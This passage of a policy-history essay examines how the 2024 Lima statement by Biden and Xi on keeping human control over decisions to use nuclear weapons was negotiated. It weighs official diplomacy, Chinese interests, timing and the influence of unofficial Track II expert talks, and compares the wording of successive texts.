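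Even the broader commitment allowed many uses of AI. McGuire complains that people often turn the commission's recommendation into a ban on AI anywhere in nuclear command and control, which he calls "profoundly wrong", since he expects AI to help greatly in detecting an attack. American officials could therefore ask China for the commitment without giving up anything their own forces wanted.

### Asking other governments to join

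On 16 February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the State Department issued a political declaration on the military use of AI, a set of voluntary principles that included human control over nuclear weapons. Reuters' *US issues declaration on responsible use of AI in the military* (2023) quotes Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, inviting all states to help put such norms into practice. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023), the United States was partly trying to head off demands from campaigners and non-aligned countries for a binding ban on autonomous weapons by offering voluntary norms instead.

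The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called the nuclear clause a central proposal of the declaration, but the version that states endorsed that November no longer mentioned nuclear weapons. It had 32 endorsements by 1 November, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first of them, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and Breaking Defense counted 45 two weeks later. Two days before the Woodside summit, Jenkins said that many governments had welcomed the clause, but that the connection between AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". Her department removed the clause so that it would not keep any government from signing. China did not sign even the shorter version. In March 2024, a commentary from the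 Center for a New American Security (CNAS) was still urging the United States to build consensus on the nuclear norms it had dropped.

The United States had failed to get a similar promise into a document signed mostly by friendly governments, which suggests that the Lima sentence was harder to secure than it sounds. But this episode is only a rough guide to China's attitude, because a government without nuclear weapons may hesitate to endorse a text on how to use them responsibly, and China, which has them, could not object on that ground.

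American officials also raised the subject with the nuclear powers. In an interview in Vienna that The Japan Times (2023) published in May, Vaddi said these countries had to discuss existing and potential threats together, including the use of AI to make decisions in a crisis. Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official, in the same city that month. He later described part of the meeting as a "candid discussion" about improving communication, according to Progressive Hub, though nothing suggests that they talked about AI and nuclear weapons.

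Sullivan made the request explicit in June 2023, in a speech to the Arms Control Association, a non-governmental group in Washington. He was worried about the Pentagon's estimate that China might have 1,500 nuclear weapons by 2035 and about Russia's recent suspension of parts of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals. The Deccan Herald reports that he wanted the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, all nuclear powers, to agree on basic precautions, such as giving notice of missile tests, setting up crisis channels and requiring a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. He did not propose a larger American arsenal in response. The newspaper added that success was unlikely soon because Chinese officials had so far refused even to discuss limits on their nuclear forces.

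By the summer of 2023, Biden's national security adviser had publicly asked for the kind of promise Xi later gave in Lima, and for more than Xi gave. Hass and Kahl published the Brookings–Tsinghua experts' common understanding ten months after his speech. The experts may have reached it earlier, but the American government clearly did not need Hass and Kahl's article to think of the request.

### Two disappointments in November 2023

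American and Chinese officials held a formal consultation on arms control and non-proliferation in November 2023. If the official account is right, this seems the natural place to have negotiated a statement about nuclear weapons. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu 2024) reports that the Americans proposed there that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline, and take steps to avoid clashes in space. Jenkins told a Senate committee in May 2024 that China had given no substantive response to any of these proposals and had declined a second meeting.

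The three proposals did not include a promise about AI. American officials may have raised one at the consultation as well, but they more likely pursued it elsewhere, and in any case this channel had closed by the spring of 2024. The arms control specialists then had nobody to negotiate with, so the official account depends on Sullivan and the other senior people who spoke directly to Wang and Xi.

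Four days before the Woodside summit, held the same month, the South China Morning Post reported, citing unidentified sources, that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. Breaking Defense relayed the report and found experts surprised by the word "ban", because neither government had shown any sign of accepting a binding limit. Matt Murray, a senior American official for the Asia-Pacific summit that Xi was attending, told reporters he did not expect an agreement on AI. But Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, said the White House was interested in talking to China about limiting AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Joe Wang, who had worked at the State Department and the National Security Council, thought a promise to keep humans in control would be the "lowest-hanging fruit" and that "even the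 craziest dictator" could probably agree to it.

The presidents announced only that their governments would talk. The newspaper may have had a real draft from its sources, or somebody may have exaggerated a proposal that one side had barely mentioned. Its report is a poor guide to what the negotiators were discussing, because it also included autonomous weapons, which were not in the Lima statement a year later either. But it does show that people close to the summit already thought a nuclear promise was possible. That fits the officials' account that the negotiation had begun by then and took another year to finish.

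Official interest in AI can also explain why it was on the Woodside agenda, without any role for Track II. Biden told reporters after the summit that almost every major leader he met wanted to talk about the effects of AI, and his administration had recently issued a sweeping executive order on it. He did not need American and Chinese weapons experts to bring the subject to his attention. This weakens the claim that AI would not have been one of the summit's deliverables without the experts' dialogues, but does not refute it, because Biden could have been very interested in AI and still not known whether China would agree to formal talks.

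### From Dean's appeal to Lima

On 2 May 2024, twelve days before the Geneva meeting, Paul Dean, a senior State Department official for arms control, publicly put the request to China. He told reporters that the United States had made a firm commitment to human control of nuclear weapons and, Asia Financial reported, said, "We would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation." An analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot* thought Washington wanted a public assurance and did not think Dean was accusing either country of planning to hand nuclear decisions to AI.

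Dean's public appeal suggests that private requests had not yet worked. Governments that expect a favourable answer in private usually avoid asking in front of reporters, since the other side may not want to appear to have given in. Although the appeal came about a month after Hass and Kahl published the Track II experts' common understanding, it did not depend on the experts' findings. Dean asked China to match a commitment that the United States had made in 2022, and Sullivan had already sought the same thing in June 2023.

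The Geneva meeting does not seem to have settled the issue of human control of nuclear weapons. The day before, an American spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority. According to four attendees cited in the Los Angeles Times story *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls.

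Sullivan's talks with Wang were the more promising channel. In August 2024 he made his first visit to China as national security adviser. At a press conference in Beijing, transcribed by the White House, he said that he had met Wang four times since May 2023 and that this visit alone had involved 14 hours of talks. He had also met Xi and Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission that runs China's armed forces. American officials had not had access to anyone in Zhang's post for eight years. Sullivan mentioned work towards another round of talks on AI safety and risks, and said the presidents would probably have a chance to meet later that year.

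He did not mention a statement about AI and nuclear weapons, as one would expect whether he was in the middle of negotiating it or the subject had not come up. His 14 hours of meetings gave him ample opportunity to discuss a single sentence with Wang or Xi, but his public remarks do not establish whether he did, which official drafted the sentence, or when Beijing accepted it.

Beijing had not publicly accepted the principle by early September. Delegates to a conference on military AI in Seoul then adopted a non-binding document with a pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control, but China did not commit itself, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported. In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan about this refusal. Either Chinese leaders changed their minds over the two months after the conference, or they were willing to state the principle to the United States but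 did not want to sign it with dozens of other countries.

Most outsiders did not expect the agreement. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) describes it as a big victory for Biden after months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks. A commentator for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) called it a surprise and asked who had known that the two countries were even discussing such things. If the officials are right, very few people knew, because Sullivan's side had kept the negotiation quiet.

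In Lima, Sullivan said little about how the statement was negotiated. When a reporter said that he had "obviously negotiated this ahead of time", he did not deny it. According to the White House transcript, he also connected the statement to Woodside, where he said the presidents had agreed to work together on the safety and risks of AI. He saw a long-term danger that two countries with large nuclear forces and advanced AI might be unable to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. On this view, the statement mattered mostly because China had agreed to make one.

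Sullivan told reporters that the American readout would present the sentence as an agreement. Vaddi later said that he would not call it one, but that in dealings with China on nuclear arms "you can call it a win" when the same sentence appears in both governments' accounts of a meeting. His remark supports the inference that officials had settled the wording beforehand, and it is more credible because he is playing down an achievement he worked on.

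### How the negotiators remember it

Sullivan (2026) gives a fuller account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, a commentary published by Project Syndicate in 2025 and republished by the Australian institute Asialink in January 2026. Sullivan concedes that the Lima sentence may look like "low-hanging fruit", the phrase Joe Wang had used before Woodside, but argues that there is no such thing with Beijing. Chinese officials were sceptical of any American proposal to reduce risk. Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so China could not agree with the United States without departing from Russia's position. Sullivan says the statement took "more than a year of negotiation".

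If that is accurate, the negotiation began before mid-November 2023, so before or around the time of Woodside. Other officials give similar figures. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva meeting, co-wrote CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), which says that Xi agreed "after a year of grinding diplomacy". Vaddi says that the United States worked for "a couple of years" to get China's statement, presumably counting from the 2022 policy. These accounts roughly agree, but they are not independent, because all three men served in the same administration and would naturally tell the story in much the same way.

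Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits on a technology as "a trap". He thought, however, that Xi and Wang were privately convinced that AI required some form of cooperation, and he said they had authorised it, though with much less urgency than the Americans felt. He called the Lima statement "a breaking of the seal". On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he described the administration's policy as half intense competition and half "intensive and deep diplomacy" with Wang. He gave the official dialogue on AI risk as an example of the cooperation this policy allowed.

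Sullivan compares official and unofficial talks only once, in the Project Syndicate commentary. He calls Track II discussions of AI valuable and says they should continue, but adds that "there is no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement". He was urging the two governments to resume talking and saying that experts could not do this for them, so the remark is probably not a judgment about who deserved the credit for Lima. He does not say whether anything the experts reported had helped him in 2023 or 2024.

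Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, wrote in 2026 that the two governments had launched a working group on nuclear command and control issues in 2024. If they did, the case for official diplomacy would be much stronger, because specialists on both sides would have had a regular forum in which to agree on the wording of the statement. But Kimmel mentions the group only in passing and gives no exact date, members or source.

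The other evidence points against Kimmel's remark about a working group. Jenkins testified in May 2024 that China had refused a second arms control meeting. Neither Sullivan nor Vaddi mentions a working group when describing the negotiation. In May 2026, Remler and Jacob Stokes recommended, as a new step, that the governments move their discussion of AI in nuclear operations "to the working level". Remler had led AI policy at the State Department, so he should have known about any existing group. Kimmel may have been thinking of the officials who prepared the Lima statement, or of a plan that was never carried out. Until someone corroborates his remark, it should not count as evidence for either side.

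### What Washington's request leaves unexplained

People who credit Track II can accept almost all of this history. American officials thought of the request, repeated it in several places and eventually got a version of it. This explains why the United States wanted the sentence but not why China agreed, which is the main question in the dispute about Lima.

The American position hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, while China's public position did. China did not join the political declaration in 2023 or commit itself in Seoul in September 2024, yet Xi accepted the principle that November. An unchanged request cannot by itself explain why China's answer changed. The negotiators can reasonably reply that persistence matters, and that they settled for a much narrower sentence than the one in American policy. But during that year of persistence, Chinese officials may also have heard from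 their own experts that the American offer was harmless.

Officials' silence about Track II is weak evidence that it played no part. Sullivan dealt with Wang and Xi, while the experts say they briefed government departments and former colleagues. If a report from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had made a junior official more confident about raising the subject, Sullivan might never have known why.

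Some officials acknowledge outside influence. Vaddi says that think tanks and academics had been discussing AI for several years by the time the Nuclear Posture Review appeared. Sullivan says that as national security adviser he consulted the heads of AI companies, investors and academics. These remarks show that the government listened to outsiders, but the discussions could all have been among Americans. McGuire's account of the commission is the only clear case of an idea moving from an advisory group into nuclear policy, and the commission was an official American body with no Chinese members.

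The influence could also have gone from the government to the dialogue. Kahl, who led the American team in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, had served in the administration that adopted human control as a rule for its own forces. The principle he and his colleagues discussed with Chinese experts was therefore already American policy. The experts' agreement may have been a test of the government's position, whether or not anyone in government asked for one. It could still have been useful to Washington as a sign that well-connected people in Beijing had no objection.

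Officials might not have given such a sign much weight. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had negotiated with China and six people involved in Track II work on AI safety to rate twelve possible subjects for official talks. The former officials thought only two, one of them nuclear risk, had a better than even chance of leading to meaningful progress. The Track II participants were more hopeful about nearly every subject. Kimmel found most of these people through his own contacts and asked them well after Lima, so the result is only suggestive. But if officials in 2023 thought the Track II experts were too hopeful, they may have discounted good news from unofficial talks.

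The three proposals that China ignored after the November 2023 consultation are a harder problem for the official account. The same administration asked for launch notifications, a hotline and rules for space during the same period, and its diplomats were just as serious about them. In May 2024, Jenkins was still promising the Senate that the United States would increase diplomatic pressure on China to be open about its nuclear forces. None of the three proposals appeared alongside the sentence on human control in Lima. American persistence cannot explain why Beijing accepted that sentence and ignored the proposals, because Washington had pressed for all of them.

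## The case that national interest and timing explain the outcome

China may have accepted the Lima sentence after ignoring the three earlier proposals because the sentence committed it to much less. Notifying the United States of missile launches would have meant repeatedly giving a rival information about China's forces, and a hotline needs officials who are allowed to answer it. The Lima sentence required only that Xi agree to it once. On this view, neither the experts nor the negotiators mattered much, because China would make such a promise whenever it was useful, and the United States had already made its own. Joe Wang made much the same argument before Woodside when he said that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree.

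### A cheap promise

Neither government seems to have wanted a machine to launch its nuclear weapons. Sullivan called human control a "straightforward proposition", according to Free Malaysia Today's report from Lima, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). What Biden promised Xi was already US policy. A month earlier, according to Nover, a Biden administration national security memo had forbidden using AI to get around the existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons.

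The promise also suits China's leaders because they already keep tight control over the use of nuclear weapons and have little reason to give that decision to software. Cunningham (2024) writes that only the top civilian and military leaders may authorise nuclear use. China has therefore given priority to negative control (preventing a launch without an order) over positive control (ensuring that the forces can carry out an order). The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People’s Republic of China* traces this to 1967, when the Central Military Commission, China's top military decision-making body, took direct command of the missile forces. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a US Air Force think tank concluded in March 2024 that Xi, who chairs the commission, has the final say and that the regional commands probably have none.

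Centralised control could in principle have the opposite effect. If an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing a handful of people, an automatic launch system would be one way to deter the attempt. But the Nautilus study found that when Chinese leaders had to choose between strict control and a missile force more likely to survive an attack, they chose strict control.

The statement leaves both armed forces free to use AI for nearly everything else. In April 2025, Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies still warned that putting AI into nuclear command and control would raise the risk of escalation, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The analyst Larry Wortzel, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), contrasts the statement with Chinese military writings that strongly advocate autonomous systems at lower levels of command.

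China did not have to accept an American definition of human control either. A year after Lima, *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, still found little clarity about what governments meant by the term. The statement also did not affect the size of China's arsenal. Beijing had refused to discuss that in 2023 because, it told Semafor, its forces were far from equal to those of the United States and Russia. In *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026), Chatham House likewise expected Beijing to avoid discussing numbers but saw a chance of progress on the nuclear risks of AI.

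Some Chinese experts may also have thought the danger remote. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, Lu Chuanying said he did not believe the current path of AI research would lead to machines with general intelligence. Xiao Qian replied that Chinese scientists argue fiercely about this. An official who shared Lu's doubts would have given up very little by promising never to let such a machine decide on nuclear war. But Lu also said that "none of us want the AI out of control", which would be a reason for China to want the promise for its own sake.

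### What China had already said in public

In December 2021, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications*. The paper called for people to keep control of weapons that use AI, be able to suspend them at any time, and bear final responsibility for them. It also asked major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI.

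China submitted the paper to a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that does not cover nuclear arms, and the paper does not mention them. The Lima sentence therefore extended an existing Chinese position to nuclear weapons. The change was small, but China had not made it publicly before.

Part of China's purpose was to appear responsible. *Tight rein on AI for military use* (2021), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, presented China's paper on regulating military AI as part of its effort to lead international security governance. *Behind Beijng’s proposal to regulate military applications of AI*, from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, similarly argued that Beijing wanted to project itself as a responsible international player. In Lima, Xi could do so beside the American president. According to China's Ministry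 of Foreign Affairs, the last of seven lessons he drew there about relations with the United States was that the two countries should "shoulder the responsibilities of major countries".

China's motives also help to explain Woodside. On 20 October 2023, less than four weeks before the summit, the foreign ministry published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It called for AI that "always remains under human control" and for countries to exchange information about governing it. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and barriers in the AI supply chain, which looks like a complaint about American export controls. Xi would have looked inconsistent if he had refused to discuss AI with Biden so soon after asking the world to discuss it. Official talks would also give his diplomats a chance to object to the export controls, as they did in Geneva.

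Chinese officials did not depend on Americans for ideas about AI and nuclear weapons. By November 2023, there was enough Chinese writing on the subject for an annotated bibliography, the European Leadership Network's *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023). Just before the Woodside summit, according to Breaking Defense, China had been showing signs of interest in renouncing AI control of nuclear weapons. This makes the summit's sentence on AI easier to explain than the experts suggest. It does not prove that unofficial talks were unnecessary, since a government can be interested in a subject and still not propose talks about it.

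The phrase "prudent and responsible" in the Lima texts suggests what China may have received in return. China's foreign ministry had asked major countries to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner" in the 2021 paper, and with a "prudent and responsible attitude" in the 2023 initiative. A defence ministry spokesman repeated the phrase two weeks after Woodside, according to *China's Defense Ministry calls for 'prudent and responsible' approach to AI* (Jiang, 2023). At Lima it appeared in the sentence next to the one on nuclear weapons. The Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson's account used the 2023 version, and the White House used the 2021 version in a statement quoted in Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024).

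American officials also like the word "responsible", so they could have written part of the phrase on military AI themselves. But the whole phrase had been standard wording for Chinese officials for three years. The most likely explanation is a modest exchange in which Washington got its sentence on nuclear weapons and Beijing got its phrase into the American readout, without either side having to change anything it was doing.

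### A departing president

Timing on the American side explains at most part of the outcome. Biden would not meet Xi again as president, he had left Woodside without a nuclear promise, and any president would rather end with an agreement than without one. That could explain why his officials settled for less than their own policy. It cannot explain why Xi agreed, because American officials had wanted a promise from China since long before Biden's last months in office. Neither Biden nor any of his negotiators has said that the approaching end of his term made them hurry.

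Xi had a clearer reason to care about the date. Donald Trump had won the presidential election eleven days before the Lima meeting and, as DW noted, had promised tariffs on Chinese goods. In the foreign ministry's main account of the meeting, Xi listed more than 20 channels of communication that the two countries had restored or created, and said he wanted to sustain the "hard-won momentum toward stability". In the ministry's other account, the spokesperson said that the meeting took place "upon request", meaning Biden's request, and that Xi was ready to work with Biden "and his successor". A short agreement on a grave subject would help show the next administration that dealing with China produced results.

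But the election could also have given Beijing a reason to wait. Biden had two months left and little to offer in return, while Trump would have four years, so Beijing might have saved the promise to bargain with Trump. The statement had no legal force, so it would not restrain Trump. And if Xi mainly wanted to steady relations before January, a hotline or launch notifications would have done more. He agreed to the American request that committed China to the least, which suggests that the small commitment mattered more than the election.

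The negotiation had also gone on for about a year by then, according to the Americans who took part, so the election can explain at most Xi's final consent. Even that is uncertain, because presidents commonly save agreements for a summit. Biden and Xi had spoken by telephone in April 2024, but Lima was their first meeting in person since Woodside. If Beijing had accepted the promise in October, before the election, the two presidents would probably still have announced it in Lima.

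### From Seoul to Lima

China's refusal to endorse the "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul is harder to reconcile with the idea that promising human control required China to give up nothing. The summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) adopted the document on 10 September 2024. China's embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to the AFP report in Fortune. Two months later, Xi accepted similar wording from Biden.

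The two sentences look alike but differ in scope. REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, the text of the blueprint, calls for "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. The difference would matter to a military planning to use AI in early warning, because a warning informs the decision.

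China probably recognized the Seoul clause, which repeats almost word for word a commitment the United States had made with Britain and France, quoted in Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. South Korean officials told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the blueprint covered much of the same ground as the American declaration on military AI. China had not joined that declaration, and endorsing the blueprint would have meant accepting similar principles, along with the nuclear clause that Washington had dropped from the declaration.

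China might also have stayed out because of which countries were involved in Seoul. The organisers had not invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine, while Ukraine and several leading NATO members signed. Yet DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* also reports that China had endorsed a vaguer "call to action" with about 60 countries at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023, so it was evidently willing to sign something in that forum. Governments added the human control clause in 2024, but they also added provisions on risk assessment and other matters, and China may have disliked any of them. *International Guidelines for Military AI* reports that roughly 30 other countries also stayed out, so China's decision was not necessarily about nuclear weapons.

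China usually says that it wants such rules made at the United Nations. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* finds that Beijing has consistently treated the conventional weapons treaty as the right place to discuss autonomous weapons. This may help to explain why China did not endorse the Seoul document, but it cannot explain why Xi agreed to the Lima statement, which was also made outside the United Nations. Xi valued making the Lima statement with Biden as an equal, whereas in Seoul China would have been just one more country endorsing a document organised by South Korea and its co-hosts.

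A meeting of two presidents also makes it easier to keep a subject separate from other disputes. Three months before Lima, Rand (2024), in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues*, warned that governments in the large nuclear forums might refuse to discuss AI in command and control without concessions on other issues. She recommended dedicated talks that started with narrower technical subjects, such as the use of AI to analyse satellite images. Biden and Xi instead addressed the subject she thought too contentious for a first step, but they did so in one sentence and attached no conditions.

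Beijing's later behaviour suggests that it objected more to the Seoul document than to the principle of human control. In February 2026, more than a year after Xi had accepted that principle, SIPRI (2026) still listed China among the countries that had not endorsed the REAIM declarations, apparently not counting the 2023 call to action.

Narrower wording and a two-country setting therefore explain the change from September to November better than the American election does. Knowing when the negotiators shortened the sentence would help to settle the question, but they have not said. If the Americans first offered the shorter version after Seoul, the wording might explain nearly everything, but if China had it in 2023 and held out for a year, the wording explains very little.

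### Distrust and Russia

A government can be reluctant to make even a promise that requires little of it when it distrusts whoever is asking. *Too Much Too Soon*, written after the Woodside summit, argues that part of the problem may have been that the United States had already committed itself to human control, so it would have conceded nothing new by agreeing to it with China. The article also suggests "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of an offer because an adversary has made it. Chinese officials who agreed with human control in general might still have wondered why the Americans wanted the agreement so much.

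Sullivan gives a similar account of Chinese suspicion and says Beijing was reluctant to be seen disagreeing with Moscow. As a negotiator, he has an obvious reason to say the agreement was difficult, but the record from before Lima supports him. The two sides made no nuclear promise at Woodside, and GZERO Media reported that in the summer of 2024 the White House was still saying China had refused to make one.

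It is less clear how much Russia held China back. Sullivan does not say which texts Moscow had opposed, and the nearest public example concerns autonomous weapons. Ten days before Lima, Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs explained a vote against a United Nations resolution on such weapons, calling the resolution's goal unacceptable (*Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, 2024). In the General Assembly vote that December, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the resolution, and China abstained, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). China's abstention was only a mild disagreement with Russia, and the resolution was not about nuclear command, but the vote shows that Beijing did not always follow Moscow on military AI.

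Michael Sheridan, a biographer of Xi, argues in a CEPA commentary that Russia may have pushed China towards the agreement. He thinks Russian talk of using tactical nuclear weapons alarmed Beijing, and reports that Xi responded when Biden asked him in late 2022 to warn Vladimir Putin against it. A leader with Xi's fear of disorder could have welcomed a chance to sound more careful than Putin. Sheridan relies heavily on his reading of Xi's character and offers no evidence from the Lima negotiation.

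If distrust was the main obstacle, China's interests explain why Xi could accept the statement but not how his officials came to believe it was harmless. Wang's long meetings with Sullivan might have convinced them, or they might have worked it out for themselves as the American request stayed the same from year to year. Chinese scholars could also have helped, since an official who distrusts an idea from an American may be less wary of it when it comes from someone at Tsinghua.

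## Whether wording and ideas passed from the unofficial talks into government

The Lima sentence looks somewhat more like what the experts had agreed than like what governments had already written, as it should if it came from the unofficial talks. The Brookings–Tsinghua experts and the two presidents dealt only with the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American government's rule in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) covers more than that, as do the promise in France, the United Kingdom and the United States' *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022) and the State Department's first declaration on military AI, as quoted in Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*.

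But the narrow version is older than any of these. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence limited its recommendation on nuclear weapons to the decision to use them, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its final report. Chris McGuire took that recommendation with him to the White House.

| Date | Text | What it requires of humans | What it covers |
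|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Final report of NSCAI | "must only be made by humans" | "decisions to authorize nuclear weapons employment" |
| 2022 | Nuclear Posture Review of the Department of Defense | "a human 'in the loop'" | "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use |
| July 2022 | Working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States | "human control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
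| February 2023 | American declaration on military AI, quoted by Inside Unmanned Systems | "human control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
| April 2024 | Brookings–Tsinghua understanding, published by Brookings | "maintain control over and be responsible for" | "the final decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint, published by REAIM | "human control and involvement" | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use |
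| November 2024 | Lima statement, in the White House readout | "maintain human control" | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The broad version also requires humans in the jobs before and after the president's decision, such as judging whether a warning is genuine and launching the missiles, at least where a government considers the job "critical". The posture review's version is the broadest because it also covers decisions to stop using nuclear weapons.

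### What copied wording looks like

Officials almost certainly copied from one of these texts, although no memo or witness confirms it. The 2022 working paper, the February 2023 declaration and the Seoul blueprint share a run of nineteen words, including the odd phrase "sovereign decisions". Few people would call a decision to launch nuclear missiles "sovereign", and three groups of drafters are very unlikely to have done so independently.

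Nothing comparable connects the experts' understanding with the Lima statement. The longest run of words they share is "decision to use nuclear weapons", which is about the plainest way to say it in English. The Lima sentence also lacks three features of the version Brookings published, which contrasts humans with AI systems, makes humans responsible for the decision as well as in control of it, and calls the decision "final".

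An American official could also have put that sentence together without knowing about the dialogue. The phrase "maintain human control" is in the 2022 working paper. "The decision to employ nuclear weapons" is in a 2020 Pentagon handbook, which NSCAI quotes as a statement of existing policy. Anyone writing for presidents rather than generals would change "employ" to "use", as the Department of Defense does in explaining when the United States would consider "the use of nuclear weapons".

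The experts' exact words may be of limited use as evidence, because Hass and Kahl summarised what both sides had come to accept rather than printing a text the two teams had adopted. They wrote in English for an American website, so the choice of words may be entirely their own. Xiao and Zhu could have given a Chinese version three weeks later, but their article left out nuclear weapons. The similarity between the experts' position and the presidents' statement lies in the scope of the promise.

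### Who made the promise smaller

People who credit the unofficial talks have a good explanation for the narrower scope, which is that the experts discovered which part of the American request Beijing could accept. The United States wanted humans involved in every critical step. China would not agree to that, and it stayed out of the Seoul blueprint, which included the broad clause. Meanwhile, the experts had found that both teams could accept human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Hass and Kahl published this in April 2024, and in November the two governments agreed only to that part.

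Unofficial talks are supposed to be good at finding this out, and American officials had few other ways to do so. The Department of Defense said in 2022 that the United States "has made little progress with the PRC" in strategic dialogue. A year earlier, NSCAI had written that China had been resisting a formal dialogue of this kind for nearly a decade. The two countries' diplomats met fairly often but seldom discussed how either side thought about nuclear weapons. An American who had spent years talking to well-connected Chinese experts might well have known something that the State Department did not.

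But NSCAI had chosen the narrow version deliberately, so nobody needed to discover it. In a footnote, the commission accepts that AI should help with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors to eliminate false alarms. These uses inform the launch decision, so the commission wanted a promise that would still allow them. It also wanted the United States to press Russia and China for similar promises. It conceded that nobody could verify them, but thought they might still help, because a country that trusts its rivals not to automate their launches has less reason to automate its own.

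More than three years before the Lima meeting, an official American commission's report had proposed most of what the two countries agreed there. The proposal was for a political commitment from China, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons, with no means of checking it. American officials widened the promise in 2022 and accepted a narrow one again in 2024. They could have returned to the commission's version without help from the experts in the unofficial talks.

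Others who shorten the principle tend to cut it in the same place. The AFP report on the Seoul summit in Fortune begins by saying that humans should make the key decisions on using nuclear weapons. When it quotes the clause, it replaces the words about informing and executing with an ellipsis. The Japan Times (2024) described the American, British and French commitments as declarations that only humans would make decisions on deploying nuclear weapons, although the three governments' written commitments went further. Journalists shorten the principle to save space and diplomats do so to get agreement, but both keep the part that hardly anyone objects to.

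Hass and Kahl also give no sign that their teams had tried and failed to agree on the broad version. They list the point about nuclear weapons among several shared understandings and do not describe any bargaining over it. If the Chinese participants had accepted "the decision" after rejecting "informing and executing", that would have been valuable news for Sullivan's staff and would now be good evidence of influence. Without such evidence, the simpler explanation is more likely, which is that the two governments wanted a sentence they could both publish, so they kept the core of a familiar principle and dropped the rest.

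### How much a match is worth

SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025) found that approaches to governing AI in nuclear weapons had centred on keeping a human in the loop. Because the proposals varied so little, a later text was likely to resemble an earlier one whoever wrote it. Similar wording is therefore weaker evidence that ideas passed from the unofficial talks into government.

If, as an illustration, a sentence limited to the decision was 90% likely if the unofficial talks influenced the negotiators and 70% likely if they did not, the match would multiply the odds of influence by 90/70, or about 1.3. A reader who had put the probability of influence at 25% would raise it to 30%, and one who had put it at 50% would raise it to about 56%.

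The 70% is the most debatable figure, because without the experts, negotiators might have chosen some other short formula, such as a promise never to let AI launch a missile. If the true figure is 45%, the match doubles the odds of influence, and the first reader's estimate rises from 25% to 40%. This is a substantial change, but he would still think influence less likely than not.

The Lima sentence lacks the experts' pairing of control with responsibility, and that omission is also evidence. Suppose negotiators who drew on the experts' version had a 30% chance of keeping the pairing, and other negotiators had a 3% chance of arriving at it independently. Its presence in the Lima statement would then have multiplied the odds that the negotiators drew on the experts' version by ten, raising the first reader's probability from 25% to 77%. Its absence multiplies those odds by 70/97, or about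 0.7, which is enough to cancel the factor of 1.3 from the match. Different numbers would change the result, but no reasonable numbers would make a match of this kind strong evidence.

People also chose which unofficial dialogue to compare with the official statement after seeing it. If Biden and Xi had instead agreed on standards for testing autonomous weapons, the group that met in Thailand would have had the better claim to have influenced them, based on its draft.

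### Who talked to whom

Ideas can pass into government without their original wording, so contacts between the experts and officials also matter. The best documented contact involves the Thailand group. According to DefenseScoop, the group's American members met Pentagon officials from policy and emerging technology offices before leaving in May 2024, told them about their plans, and intended to meet them again afterwards to discuss the outcome. One participant described less formal contact, over beer with old colleagues.

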